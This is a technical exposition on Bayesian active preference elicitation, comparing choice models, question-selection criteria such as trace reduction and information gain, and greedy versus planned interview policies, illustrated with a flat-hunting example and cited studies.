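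A Bayesian agent also has guarantees for its reduction in the trace when the list is divided into groups. In *Two-Sided Weak Submodularity for Matroid Constrained Optimization and Regression*, Thiery and Ward (2023) prove that a randomised greedy method guarantees ρ²/(1 + ρ²) of the best reduction on such lists. For independent weights with variance 1, questions of length one and σ² = 10, the guarantee is 45%, up from 23% in the previous analysis. When ρ is above about 0.72, their local search has a better guarantee, which approaches 63% as ρ approaches one.

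## What changes when the person chooses between two options?

So far the flat-hunter has answered every question with a sum of money. In a comparison question, she says only which of two flats she would rather rent. A choice is easier to give but provides the agent with less information. On average, it lowers the trace by at most 64% as much as an answer in money would.

### A choice as a noisy report about a plane

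Suppose the agent shows her two flats at a time. The first differs from the second by the features u and costs b more per month, in tens of euros. Those features are worth u·θ to her, so if she never made mistakes, she would take the first flat whenever u·θ > b. With the same Gaussian error ε as before, she takes it when u·θ + ε > b, which has probability

P(first flat) = Φ((u·θ − b)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. Statisticians call this the probit model.

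The points with u·θ = b form a straight line on the graph of her possible weights. With three weights they form a plane, and with more a hyperplane. Her choice is noisy evidence of which side of this boundary θ lies on. If θ lies on the boundary, the flats are equally good value and she is equally likely to choose either. If one flat is €20 better value than the other, she picks it 98% of the time.

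The σ² in this formula is the variance of the error in the whole comparison. *Bayesian active learning for choice models with deep Gaussian processes* (2018) gives each option its own error instead, so the error in the difference has twice the variance of either option's error.

The main alternative is the logistic model, 1/(1 + e^(−k(u·θ − b))), where a larger k means more reliable answers. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) derives both models by assuming that the person compares utilities with random errors added. Gaussian errors give the probit model, and Gumbel errors, which are skewed, give the logistic one. With k = 1.7/σ, the two curves stay within about one percentage point of each other, but large mistakes are much rarer under the probit model. The chance that the flat-hunter picks a flat that is €40 worse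 value is about 1 in 32,000 under the probit model and 1 in 900 under the logistic model. A careless click therefore distorts the agent's beliefs more if the agent assumes the probit model. The tutorial also covers people who can't tell similar options apart and people with several conflicting utilities, whom neither curve describes well.

### What one bit is worth

With a Gaussian belief and probit answers, the agent can calculate exactly how much a comparison will lower the trace on average. The person's choice reveals only whether the noisy score z = u·θ + ε is above b. If she reported z itself, as in a numerical answer, the trace would fall by uᵀΣ²u / (σ² + uᵀΣu), as before.

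Before she chooses, the agent's forecast of z has mean u·m and standard deviation s = √(σ² + uᵀΣu). Let

t = (u·m − b)/s

be the distance from the plane to the mean, in standard deviations of the noisy score. The agent then expects her to take the first flat with probability Φ(t). Write φ(t) for the height of the standard bell curve at t. If she takes the first flat, the agent's estimate of z rises by sφ(t)/Φ(t). If she takes the second, it falls by sφ(t)/(1 − Φ(t)). Weighting the squares of these two shifts by their probabilities gives

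s² φ(t)² / (Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t))),

which is the part of z's variance that her choice removes on average. Her choice carries information about θ only through z, so the trace shrinks by the same fraction of what z would have achieved. The expected fall in the trace is

uᵀΣ²u / (σ² + uᵀΣu) × φ(t)² / (Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t))).

The second factor depends only on how predictable her choice is.

| Distance t | Chance of the likelier choice | Fall in trace, as a share of a numerical answer's |
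|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 58% |
| 1 | 84% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 27% |
| 2 | 98% | 13% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% |

At t = 0 the factor is (1/2π)/(1/4) = 2/π, or about 64%. So a balanced comparison, in which the agent thinks the person is equally likely to choose either option, achieves about 64% of the reduction that a numerical answer would. The reduction falls to almost nothing when the agent is already nearly certain which option the person will choose.

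The same factor appears in the engineering problem of estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution when a sensor may send only one bit about each measurement. In *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements*, Kipnis and Duchi (2017) note that the factor is known to fall steadily on either side of its peak of 2/π. They use this to prove that, in the long run, one-bit answers require at least π/2 (about 1.57) times as many measurements as full measurements would for the same accuracy, even if the sensor adjusts its threshold after every bit. Moving the threshold a small step up or down after each bit and averaging the thresholds achieves this ratio. A fixed threshold can do far worse, and in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, Kipnis and Duchi (2019) calculate that its efficiency is below 15% if it is two or more standard deviations from the true mean. They also show that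 adjusting the threshold just once, after a good first estimate, is enough to reach the best long-run accuracy.

In a short interview, comparisons cost more than the ratio of 1.57 suggests. A balanced comparison has the same effect on the covariance as a numerical answer with noise variance

(π/2)σ² + (π/2 − 1)uᵀΣu.

The second term comes from the agent's own uncertainty. Even if she never made a mistake, a balanced choice would only rule out half of the possible weights, which leaves 36% of the variance in the direction of the question. For the flat-hunter's first question, about comfort overall, the equivalent noise variance is 4.4 instead of 1. A numerical answer lowers the trace from 6 to 1.83, while a comparison lowers it to 3.35. The agent needs three comparisons to get down to 1.83, if it replaces its beliefs with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance after each one. As the agent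 becomes more certain, the second term shrinks, and the number of comparisons needed to match one numerical answer approaches 1.57.

### Balance against uncertainty

A good comparison therefore needs a direction in which the agent is uncertain and a choice that it can't predict. If the agent can set the rents, it can get both by picking the principal direction and setting the difference in rent to the extra amount it expects the flat-hunter to pay for the better flat. The first flat would then be 0.71 steps brighter and 0.71 steps quieter than the second, and cost €57 more. If she takes it, the agent's best guess moves from (4, 4) to (5.15, 5.15), and if she doesn't, it moves to (2.85, 2.85). The trace is 3.35 in either case.

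Now suppose all the flats cost the same. The plane u·θ = 0 then always passes through the origin, and the two aims conflict. The agent is very unsure how much she would pay for comfort, but almost certain that she would take a brighter, quieter flat at no extra cost.

| First flat compared with the second | Chance she takes it | Fall in trace from a numerical answer | Expected fall from a choice |
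|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 brighter, 0.71 quieter | 99% | 4.17 | 0.31 |
| 1 brighter | 98% | 3.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.92 brighter, 0.38 noisier | 91% | 1.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.71 brighter, 0.71 noisier | 50% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.71 brighter, 0.71 quieter, €57 dearer | 50% | 4.17 | 2.65 |

The best equal-rent pair is in the third row, and the agent is already 91% sure which option she will choose. Insisting on the most uncertain direction or on perfect balance would achieve little more than half as much. Varying the rent achieves nearly five times as much as the best equal-rent comparison, so an agent should include a price in its comparisons if it can.

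After an unbalanced comparison, the remaining uncertainty depends on what she chooses. At t = 1, the likelier choice removes 37% as much variance as a numerical answer, and the less likely choice removes 80% as much. The agent can therefore no longer work out its whole list of questions before the interview, which gives it a reason to plan for the different answers it may get.

In *Scalable and Efficient Comparison-based Search without Features*, Chumbalov, Maystre and Grossglauser (2019) judge questions by information gain instead of the trace. Their agent looks for an item that a person has in mind, such as a face, by asking which of two items is more similar to it. They prove that among all planes through the mean of a Gaussian belief, the one perpendicular to the principal direction gives the greatest information gain. For balanced comparisons of length one, the same question therefore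 minimises the trace and maximises the information gain.

### When beliefs stop being Gaussian

To update its beliefs, the agent multiplies the prior density by the probability of the person's choice. If the flat-hunter takes the dearer flat, this thins the cloud on one side of the plane and leaves a longer tail on the other. For probit answers, *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) shows that the exact posterior is a skew-normal distribution, a lopsided version of the Gaussian. The formula for the expected fall in the trace is therefore exact for the first comparison and approximate afterwards.

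A common remedy is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that fits it at its peak. The agent first finds the most probable preference vector given all the answers. It then measures how sharply the logarithm of the posterior density curves downwards there, and takes the inverse of that curvature as the new covariance matrix. The resulting precision has a familiar form,

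Σ⁻¹ + w₁u₁u₁ᵀ + w₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …,

where Σ is the prior covariance and each comparison adds a term, just as a numerical answer does. In the logistic model, the weight w is k²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of her choice at the most probable θ. A choice that seems obvious there has a p close to 1 and adds almost nothing.

According to Benavoli and Azzimonti, Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed the Laplace approximation for preference learning with Gaussian processes in 2005. It can be noticeably wrong, because the peak of a skewed distribution isn't its mean. After the flat-hunter chooses the more expensive flat, the true posterior mean is (5.15, 5.15) and the trace is 3.35. The Laplace approximation gives (4.82, 4.82) and 2.91, so the agent underestimates its uncertainty about her tastes.

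Matching moments avoids this error. After each choice, Chumbalov and colleagues replace the posterior with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. For probit answers both have closed formulas, and the update takes about d² operations for d features. The mean and covariance are exact after the first comparison, but the agent discards the skew each time, so errors can build up. Expectation propagation refines this method by refitting earlier answers. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, compared it with the Laplace approximation on yes-or-no data and found it better, and surprisingly accurate when checked against a sophisticated simulation method. An agent may not need an approximation, since *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) shows how to compute the exact posterior for probit comparisons.

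### The cost of minimising the trace directly

Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, set out to minimise the expected squared error of the posterior mean, which is the trace, and concluded that doing so directly would take too much computation. They place people and items on the same map, and a person prefers whichever item is closer to her own position. This suits tastes where more isn't always better. A map of coffees might have axes for strength and sweetness, and θ would be the drinker's ideal cup. For two items at p and q, the probability that she prefers p is the logistic function of

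k(a·θ − b), with a = 2(p − q) and b = ‖p‖² − ‖q‖².

The plane a·θ = b lies halfway between the two items and at right angles to the line joining them. The agent can therefore move the plane by choosing a different pair, and doesn't need a price to balance the comparison.

Canal and colleagues keep the exact posterior, which has no convenient formula, and represent it by random samples. To find the expected trace after a comparison, the agent would need a fresh batch of samples for each possible choice in every candidate pair, and a catalogue of 10,000 items has about 50 million pairs. Information gain takes less computation because it depends only on the current beliefs, so one batch of samples is enough to score every pair. A pair scores well if the agent can't predict the choice now but could if it knew θ.

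The link between the two criteria goes through the determinant of the posterior covariance. For any covariance matrix of d weights,

tr Σ ≥ d (det Σ)^(1/d),

because the average of the eigenvalues is never below their geometric mean. A small trace therefore requires a small determinant. The converse is false. With variances of 10 and 0.001, the right side is only 0.2, while the trace is 10. Canal and colleagues then bound the determinant from both sides using the entropy of the beliefs, which is what information gain reduces. This holds for any log-concave posterior, meaning one whose log density curves downwards everywhere, and theirs always is. The bounds are loose, however. In four dimensions they allow two beliefs with equal entropy to differ by a factor of about 220 in (det Σ)^(1/4). So the theory makes information gain a plausible substitute for the trace but doesn't guarantee that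 it is a good one.

An agent with a Gaussian approximation can also avoid the heavy computation that Canal and colleagues describe, which comes from using the exact posterior. The formula with the factor φ(t)²/(Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t))) gives the expected trace for a pair in about d² operations and needs no samples, so minimising the trace takes about as little computation as any alternative.

They also prove a limit on what any method can achieve. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere in a cube with sides of length one, then after i comparisons the expected squared error is at least

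d · 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe).

A choice between two options carries at most one bit, so i comparisons can lower the entropy by at most i bits. The inequality between trace and determinant turns this into a lower bound on the squared error. This bound falls by a factor of four for every d comparisons, where d is the number of features. With ten features, the agent therefore needs roughly ten comparisons to halve its typical error, even if the questions are ideal and the person never makes mistakes. With noisy answers, the error eventually falls much more slowly than this exponential rate. The result of Kipnis and Duchi implies that the error variance for a single weight can't fall faster than about 1.57σ²/n after n comparisons of length one.

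### Two cheaper rules

Canal and colleagues propose two rules that imitate information gain. The first, "equiprobable, max-variance", looks for a comparison in which each choice has probability one half and the direction has the largest variance. For a fixed list of pairs, it picks the one with the highest value of

k√(aᵀΣa) − λ|P − ½|,

where P is the probability that she prefers a given one of the two items and λ sets how much balance matters. The agent has to estimate P from samples for every pair, so this takes about as long as computing the information gain.

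The second rule, "mean-cut, max-variance", replaces the term for balance with the distance from the plane to the posterior mean. The agent computes the mean and covariance once, and then each pair takes about d² operations. With four dimensions, 1,000 samples and 50,000 candidate pairs, this is a few hundred times less work. A plane through the mean is also reasonably balanced, because each choice has a probability between about 37% and 63% for any log-concave belief when the agent's uncertainty is large compared with the noise.

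If the belief is Gaussian and any pair is available, both rules pick the comparison that lowers the trace most. If the belief is skewed, they may not. For a single weight and a person who makes no mistakes, Kipnis and Duchi show that the best threshold for squared error is halfway between the two estimates that the agent would hold after the two possible answers. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a long right tail, the two answers are equally likely at a threshold of 0.69, but the best threshold is 1.59, above even the mean. The agent is already 80% sure of the answer there, but the question is still useful because large errors come from the tail. On a fixed list, someone also has to tune λ, whereas the formula for the expected trace weighs balance against uncertainty with no parameter to tune.

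For the first rule, Canal and colleagues also bound the expected number of comparisons needed to bring (det Σ)^(1/d) below a target ε. If the person makes no mistakes, it grows in proportion to d log(1/ε), which is the best possible rate. Noise adds a term proportional to d² log(1/ε)/ε. This bound applies to the volume of the uncertainty, not the trace. For the trace, Chumbalov and colleagues show that if an item exists at every point of the map, the trace of their approximate Gaussian goes to zero as the questions continue, and the Gaussian's mean converges to the person's target with probability one.

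Their method is also fast because it doesn't score any pairs. The agent draws a point at random from its beliefs, reflects it across the best plane, and shows the item closest to each point. In simulations with 100 items, the greedy search by information gain found the target after 6.5 comparisons on average. Their method needed two more but took several orders of magnitude less computing time.

### Simulated tastes in food

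To test their rules, Canal and colleagues built a map of 10,000 foods from 958,479 crowdsourced judgements about which of two foods was more like a third. They placed simulated people at random on the map and generated each person's choices from the logistic model, with a noise level fitted to the crowdsourced judgements. They averaged the results over 50 simulated people, each of whom answered 80 questions.

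On a four-dimensional map, both rules had about the same squared error as information gain. All three did much better than random pairs and two earlier methods for choosing comparisons. Random pairs, with the posterior mean as the estimate, also beat both earlier methods, so in this test a good model of the answers helped more than choosing questions carefully without one. The earlier methods don't account for noise when they choose a pair, although one of them repeats each question several times and takes a majority vote.

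In another test, the generated choices had Gaussian errors, but the agent still assumed logistic ones. Every method became less accurate, but their order stayed the same. The agent also ranked random sets of 15 foods for each person. The paper's rules produced more accurate rankings than one of the earlier methods, which was designed for ranking. None of these tests included an agent that minimised the trace directly, so we can't tell from them how much squared error the substitutes add.

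### Pairs that are too close or too far apart

In the probit and logistic models with fixed noise, the most reliable comparisons are between items that differ enormously. That isn't so in the model of Nadagouda and colleagues mentioned earlier, where the noise grows with an item's squared distance from the person's ideal point. On the same kind of map, the probability that she prefers p to q is a symmetric S-shaped function, such as the logistic, of

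(‖θ − q‖² − ‖θ − p‖²) / (σ₀ √(‖θ − q‖⁴ + ‖θ − p‖⁴)),

where σ₀ sets the overall noise. Suppose the two items lie at a distance r on either side of the agent's best guess. When r is close to zero, the numerator vanishes and her choice is a coin toss. When r is very large, the numerator grows in proportion to r but the denominator grows with r², so her choice again approaches a coin toss. It is most reliable somewhere in between.

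The best direction is still the principal one. If the beliefs are Gaussian, putting the midpoint of the pair at the posterior mean makes both choices equally likely. The agent should then pick the pair that makes the person's choice as predictable as possible once θ is known. For a given r and a given distance of θ from the mean, her choice is more predictable the closer θ lies to the line through the two items. The pair should therefore lie along the direction in which θ is most likely to be far from the mean, which is the principal direction. The published proof treats the distance of θ from the mean as fixed, but this distance varies with the position of θ along the line. In two dimensions a symmetry argument closes this gap, because at every distance the possible values of θ cluster around the principal direction.

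Nadagouda and colleagues derive a rough value of √(tr Σ) for the best r, so the trace gives an approximate distance between each item and the best guess. This distance is about 2.4 units when the trace is 6, and half that when the trace is 1.5. The agent therefore starts by comparing very different items and moves on to more similar ones as it learns. The best distance also depends on the noise, so Nadagouda and colleagues use √(tr Σ) only to start their search for it. They choose r and the direction by information gain, not by the trace.

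One test involved tuning the controller of a simulated robot that follows a path. Each comparison was between two versions of the controller, much as an engineer might judge which of two runs looks smoother. The paper's method achieved the lowest tracking error in every experiment, though choosing from a pool of candidate settings by information gain did about as well in some.

The food judgements offer some indirect evidence on whether people find distant pairs harder. Canal and colleagues considered three ways in which k might depend on the distance between two items. It could be constant, so that distant pairs are easier. It could be inversely proportional to the distance, so that only the position of the plane matters. Or it could fall exponentially with distance, so that distant pairs become very unreliable. With Gaussian errors, the constant k fitted the judgements best on a three-dimensional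 map, and the inversely proportional k fitted best on maps with five, seven, nine and twelve dimensions. The exponential k was never the best fit on these maps. So on most maps, people's answers didn't become more reliable as items moved further apart, but there was no sign of a steep decline in reliability either. These people were judging how similar foods were, though, and choosing what they would rather eat may be different.

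## When is it worth planning ahead if answers change what is unknown?

The agent could fix its whole list of questions in advance if the flat-hunter answered with amounts of money. With comparisons, the best next question usually depends on what the flat-hunter has chosen so far, so an agent that plans ahead needs a plan for each possible answer.

### Planning over beliefs

Because the exact posterior after a comparison isn't Gaussian, the plan has to work with the agent's whole belief, b, instead of a mean and a covariance matrix. As before, J is the smallest expected final trace still within reach after t questions. The person takes the first option with probability P₁, which turns b into b₁, or the second with probability P₂, which turns b into b₂. Then

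J(T, b) = the trace of the covariance of b

J(t, b) = the minimum over comparisons of P₁ J(t + 1, b₁) + P₂ J(t + 1, b₂).

Solving this exactly is feasible only for tiny problems. With 100 candidate pairs, each step has 200 combinations of pair and answer, so a ten-question interview can go in about 10²³ ways. For a market with 499,500 pairs of flats, even a two-question plan requires computing about 500 billion scores.

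In 2002, Craig Boutilier formulated preference elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't directly observe the state (here, the person's preferences) and has to act on a belief about it. Many POMDP solvers store J as a collection of functions that are linear in the belief. Huan and Marzouk argue that these solvers generally don't suit experimental design, because no useful reward for ranking experiments is linear in the belief. The trace isn't linear, since it subtracts the square of the mean. An agent could avoid this problem by treating its final estimate a as one more action. For a fixed a, the expected squared error is linear in the belief, and the trace is the smallest such error over all a. But the solver would then need a finite grid of preference vectors, and ten levels for each of ten weights gives ten billion points.

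Planning is easier if the agent sets the rents so that every comparison is balanced, and matches moments after each answer to keep its beliefs Gaussian, because the covariance again doesn't depend on the answers. Two comparisons about comfort overall then lower the flat-hunter's trace from 6 to 2.30, the lowest that two balanced comparisons can reach. The greedy policy chooses both, because the first removes so little variance that comfort overall is still the least-known direction afterwards. With two answers in money, by contrast, the greedy policy left a trace 6.7% higher than the best plan did. Planning over answers matters more when the agent can't balance its comparisons, or when its beliefs are far from Gaussian.

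### An answer can leave the agent less certain

No question raises the trace on average, but a particular answer can. The average can't rise because the expected fall equals the expected squared distance the best guess moves. Suppose θ is a single number, either 0 or 1, and the agent is 90% sure it is 1. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The agent asks which it is, and the person answers correctly 90% of the time. If she says 1, the agent becomes 98.8% sure and the variance drops to 0.012. If she says 0, her answer exactly offsets the prior, so the agent is left at 50% and the variance rises to 0.25. She says 0 with probability 18%, so the expected variance is 0.055.

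In the probit and logistic models with a Gaussian prior, a surprising choice can raise the trace from one question to the next, but never above its value before the first question, because each choice multiplies the density by a function whose logarithm is concave.

### When the greedy question is the wrong start

Now let θ be 0, 1, 2 or 10 with equal probability, so its variance is 15.69. The agent may ask two questions of the form "is θ above this threshold?", and the person always answers correctly. The table assumes the best possible second question.

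| First question | Expected variance after one question | After two |
|---|---|---|
| Is θ above 0? | 12.17 | 0.125 |
| Is θ above 1? | 8.13 | 0 |
| Is θ above 2? | 0.50 | 0.125 |

The greedy agent asks whether θ is above 2, which separates 10 from the rest. Three times out of four, it then has three values left and only one question, and one yes-or-no answer can't distinguish three values. Splitting the values in half looks much worse after one question, because 2 and 10 may both remain, but the second question then always identifies θ.

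The greedy agent has removed 99.2% of the variance, but the plan removes all of it, so there can be no limit here on the ratio of the greedy trace to the best one. When answers were in money and the agent could choose any direction, the greedy trace was at most an eighth above the best.

The example depends on the answers being almost perfect. Here is the expected variance after two questions when the person sometimes answers wrongly, again using the best second question.

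| Wrong answers | Starting with "above 2?" | Starting with "above 1?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 3.88 | 4.91 |

The largest error comes from confusing 10 with a small number. Even when only one answer in a hundred is wrong, guarding against that mistake reduces the expected variance more than telling 0 from 1, so the greedy first question, "above 2?", is also the best one. After a yes, the greedy agent asks the same question again as a check, and after a no it asks whether θ is above 1. If it had to fix both questions in advance and 10% of answers were wrong, its best choice would be to ask "above 2?" twice, which leaves an expected posterior variance of 4.02.

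### Where greedy questions are the best plan for information

For information gain, the greedy policy can be optimal over an interview of any length. In *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, Stephen Pallone, Peter Frazier and Shane Henderson prove this. They assume that the preference vector θ and the options determine a true answer, which the person then misreports with probabilities that don't depend on θ or on earlier answers.

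For two options, let e be the probability of a mistake and p the probability, under the agent's beliefs, that the person truly prefers the first option. The expected information gain is

h(p + e − 2pe) − h(e), where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what she will say, and the second is the part of it that comes from her mistakes. The gain is largest at p = ½, where it is 1 − h(e), or 0.53 bits if she makes mistakes 10% of the time. This maximum is the same at every step, whatever she has answered before. Information gains add up over an interview, so T questions can't yield more than T(1 − h(e)) bits. An agent that finds a question with p = ½ every time reaches this limit, so no plan can beat it.

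The agent also has to be able to find a balanced question, which it always can if it can design the options freely, even at equal prices. As it turns the plane u·θ = 0 through half a circle, the probability on one side changes smoothly from p to 1 − p, so at some point it is one half. If one kind of mistake is more common than the other, the ideal split is uneven and can be impossible to find. For example, if the belief is symmetric about the origin, only even splits are available. Pallone and colleagues show that entropy can still fall at a steady rate in that case, though more slowly than the ideal.

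The assumption about mistakes is strong. It requires the flat-hunter to pick the worse flat equally often whether the two flats are nearly equal or one is far better. The proof doesn't apply to the probit and logistic models, because large mistakes are rare in those models.

To test the method, Pallone and colleagues simulated readers choosing among 13,108 condensed-matter physics papers from 2014. They described each paper by its mix of topics and fitted a Gaussian prior to a sample of papers. One agent chose questions to maximise information gain. The other chose questions to minimise its chance of wrongly predicting the reader's choice between two random papers if tested immediately afterwards. Both picked from 15 randomly drawn papers at each step. Averaged over 100 simulated runs, each agent did slightly better than the other on its own measure. The computation that the second agent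 needed to consider 15 papers would have let the information agent consider 149.

Neither agent planned ahead, so the test doesn't measure what planning would have gained. It does show that the number of options in a question can matter. In the main setting, the simulated reader gave her true answer 70% of the time and otherwise picked at random. At that rate, an answer yields up to 0.39 bits for a pair and up to 0.66 for a set of three. But when answers were noisier or the prior was informative, the agent that minimised wrong predictions did better with pairs than with sets of three. In the noisiest setting, neither agent learned anything about the reader's preferences from sets of three. Pallone and colleagues also prove that an agent can't predict choices well without first lowering the entropy, but their bound never rises above zero for choices between two papers, the only kind they tested.

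### Bits that are worth different amounts

The proof fails for the trace because one bit of information can reduce squared error by different amounts. Suppose the belief over two weights is Gaussian, with variances 100 and 1, and the person never makes a mistake. A balanced comparison along either axis yields one bit. It removes 2/π of the variance along that axis, so it lowers the trace by 63.7 on the first axis and by 0.637 on the second. An agent that maximises information gain has no reason to prefer the first comparison.

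The largest possible fall in the trace also changes as the interview goes on. The comparison along the first axis reduces the trace from 101 to 37.3, so no later question can reduce it by as much. The entropy proof requires a maximum that stays the same after every answer, and the trace doesn't have one. In the four-value example with 10% wrong answers, an agent that always asks the most informative question starts with "above 1?" and ends with a variance of 5.16, compared with 3.88 for the agent that greedily minimises the trace.

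The two criteria can disagree even more when there is only one unknown. In the noisy version of twenty questions, a player looks for a number between 0 and 1 by asking whether it lies in some region, and each answer is wrong with a fixed probability. Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012) proved that the greedy policy minimises the expected entropy for any number of questions. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (Tsiligkaridis, Sadler and Hero, 2013) extends the result to several people answering about the same target. Questioning them one after another lowers the expected entropy no more than questioning them all at once, even though the player can use each reply to choose the next question. But if the player doesn't know how often people make mistakes, the expected fall in entropy varies from step to step, and the best question is no longer the one that halves the probability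 at the median. This matters for preference interviews because an agent rarely knows beforehand how reliable a person is.

Many different questions split the probability in half. *Unequal Error Protection Querying Policies for the Noisy 20 Questions Problem* (Chung, Sadler and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways of choosing them. The bisection policy asks whether the unknown number lies above the median of the current belief. The dyadic policy asks for the number's binary digits one after another. Both lower the entropy by the maximum amount at every step, but the dyadic policy asks for each digit only once, so it never corrects a mistake in the first digit. With 10% wrong answers, its variance starts at 0.083 and never falls below 0.03, however many questions the player asks. For a close variant of bisection, the paper's bounds imply that the mean squared error keeps falling, by at least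 about 14% per question in the long run.

Chung and colleagues also prove that among all questions that split the probability in half, the one at the median gives the largest expected fall in variance, because it puts the player's two possible new estimates as far apart as possible. They point out that this doesn't make bisection the best policy for a whole game. The median question isn't always the best single question either, since the uneven split "above 2?" lowered the variance most in the four-value example.

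Zhou and Hero (2019), in *Resolution Limits for the Noisy Non-Adaptive 20 Questions Problem*, make the same objection to entropy, which weights the first binary digit the same as a much later one. With exact answers, the first digit lowers the variance 262,144 times as much as the tenth. Most work on these games has nevertheless used entropy. *Probabilistic Group Testing under Sum Observations* (2014) considers a search for several objects at once and finds that the greedy policy reduces entropy more than the dyadic policy does. It leaves squared error for later research.

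### Diminishing returns when the agent reacts to answers

The 63% guarantee for greedy selection applies to fixed lists of questions. In 2011, Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause extended it to policies that react to answers, using a property called adaptive submodularity. This property means that a question's expected benefit, given the answers so far, never grows as more answers come in. If this holds and no question ever does harm on average, the greedy policy achieves at least 63% of the expected benefit of the best policy with the same number of questions.

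The trace lacks this property. When the agent is 90% sure that θ is 1, a question with a 90% reliable answer lowers the variance by 0.035 on average. If the answer contradicts the agent's belief, asking again lowers the variance by 0.16. Information gain lacks the property too, since the expected gain in the same example rises from 0.21 bits to 0.53. Its returns diminish on average over the earlier answers, but not after every particular answer. Huan and Marzouk mention earlier research that used the diminishing returns of information gain to decide when to stop experimenting, and note that this was possible only because the problems were linear and Gaussian.

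The total prior probability of the preference vectors ruled out by exact answers does qualify. Suppose a question divides the remaining vectors into two groups with prior probabilities a and b. The answer rules out the second group with probability a/(a + b) and the first with probability b/(a + b), so the expected probability ruled out is 2ab/(a + b). Earlier answers can only reduce a and b, and so can only reduce this amount. An agent that always asks the question expected to rule out the most probability therefore has the 63% guarantee, but only for the probability ruled out. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, a balanced comparison along either axis rules out half the probability.

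### Approximate plans

Approximate dynamic programming keeps the backward recursion but replaces J with a formula that is easy to evaluate. Huan and Marzouk use a polynomial in the belief's mean and log variance. They simulate many sequences of experiments, record the beliefs that occur, and fit a polynomial for each stage, working backward from the last. The first simulations choose experiments at random. Later ones mix random choices with choices from the current plan, so that the formula becomes most accurate for beliefs that a good plan leads to. Nearly all the computing happens before the first real experiment.

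On a problem with two experiments, where the best possible score is known to be 0.783, the method scored between 0.74 and 0.78, while random choices scored −8.5. But errors in the formula for a late stage carry over to the formulas for all earlier stages and can grow exponentially. Huan and Marzouk store each belief as a grid of points, which they consider practical for one unknown or perhaps two. An interview about ten weights would need a more compact description of each belief, such as a Gaussian approximation.

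One of their examples shows how a greedy choice can leave worse options for the next one. A vehicle measures a chemical plume twice to locate its source, which lies somewhere around position 0. The vehicle starts at 5.5 and can move at most 3 units before each measurement. After the first measurement, wind carries the plume 10 units to the right. The greedy policy usually sends the vehicle left, towards the plume. If it goes the full 3 units, it can get no further right than 5.5 by the second measurement, when the centre of the plume is near 10. A planner whose model includes the wind can account for this when choosing the first move.

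Some questions are useful mainly because they make later ones better. A person's answer to "Do you drive to work?" may reveal nothing about how much she values a short commute, but the agent can use it to decide whether to ask about parking or about trains. A greedy agent assigns no value to such a question, whether it scores questions by the trace or by information gain.

### Learned policies and what they gain

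The newest planners train a neural network to choose the questions. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to Deep Adaptive Design, a 2021 method whose network takes all the questions and answers so far and outputs the next question. Each training run draws a θ from the prior and simulates a whole interview. The interview's score is how much more probable the answers are under the θ that generated them than under a mixture of that θ and others drawn from the prior. On average, this score never exceeds the total information gain, and it gets closer to it as the number of other draws increases. The method therefore rewards the interview as a whole and doesn't need to compute a posterior during it.

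An agent could be trained to minimise the trace in much the same way. The true θ is known in every simulated interview, so training can penalise the squared error of the final estimate. If that estimate is the posterior mean, the average penalty is the expected trace. *JADAI* (2025) already trains a network to approximate the posterior after any number of answers, alongside the one that picks the questions.

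Kriz and colleagues measured the benefit of planning in an artificial diagnosis task. The task has 32 possible diseases and 25 tests. Twenty-four of the tests come in three blocks of eight, and only one block is informative for a given patient. The remaining test identifies that block but gives no information about the disease. The researchers trained a small language model twice, once to maximise the information from the next test and once to maximise the information from the next two. The table shows how often the test results were enough to identify the disease.

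| Tests so far | Trained to look one test ahead | Trained to look two tests ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 75.0% |

The model that planned further ahead learned to start with the test that identifies the block. The figures come from one training run per version, on a task designed to require planning.

Planning ahead helped much less in an ordinary game of Twenty Questions about animals. Kriz and colleagues trained language models to look one, two or three questions ahead. Over the next three questions, the two-step model gained 0.0116 nats more information per question than the one-step model (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The one-step model gained about 0.33 nats per question over full games, so the improvement is roughly 3% or 4%. On the very next question, the two-step model did slightly worse. Models trained to look ahead were also more accurate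 at predicting other facts about a hidden object after five questions, but this advantage had disappeared by the twentieth.

In a separate simulation, GPT-5 proposed four candidates for the next question. Choosing the one with the largest expected gain over two questions left 25.8 animals possible after both, compared with 28.0 when choosing by the expected gain from the first question alone. The question with the best immediate gain was also the best over a longer run of questions in only about 20% to 40% of early positions, rising to 60% to 70% after eight to ten questions. Planning therefore often changed which question was chosen, mostly near the start, but made only a modest difference to the result.

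The clearer advantage of a learned policy is speed. The one-step model took 39 seconds per game, while a method that estimates information gain during the game took about 40 minutes. But the policy depends heavily on the prior used in training. When Kriz and colleagues trained a model only on mammals, it identified 16.7% of the animals in a general test, compared with 41.3% for a model trained on the same number of animals of all kinds. Every animal in its training was a mammal, so asking "is it a mammal?" had never been useful. An agent trained on simulated people with typical tastes could likewise do poorly with someone whose tastes are unusual. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) describes a policy that accepts extra knowledge at the start of an interview and uses a learned filter to estimate how reliable it is.

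## When does another criterion serve the decision better?

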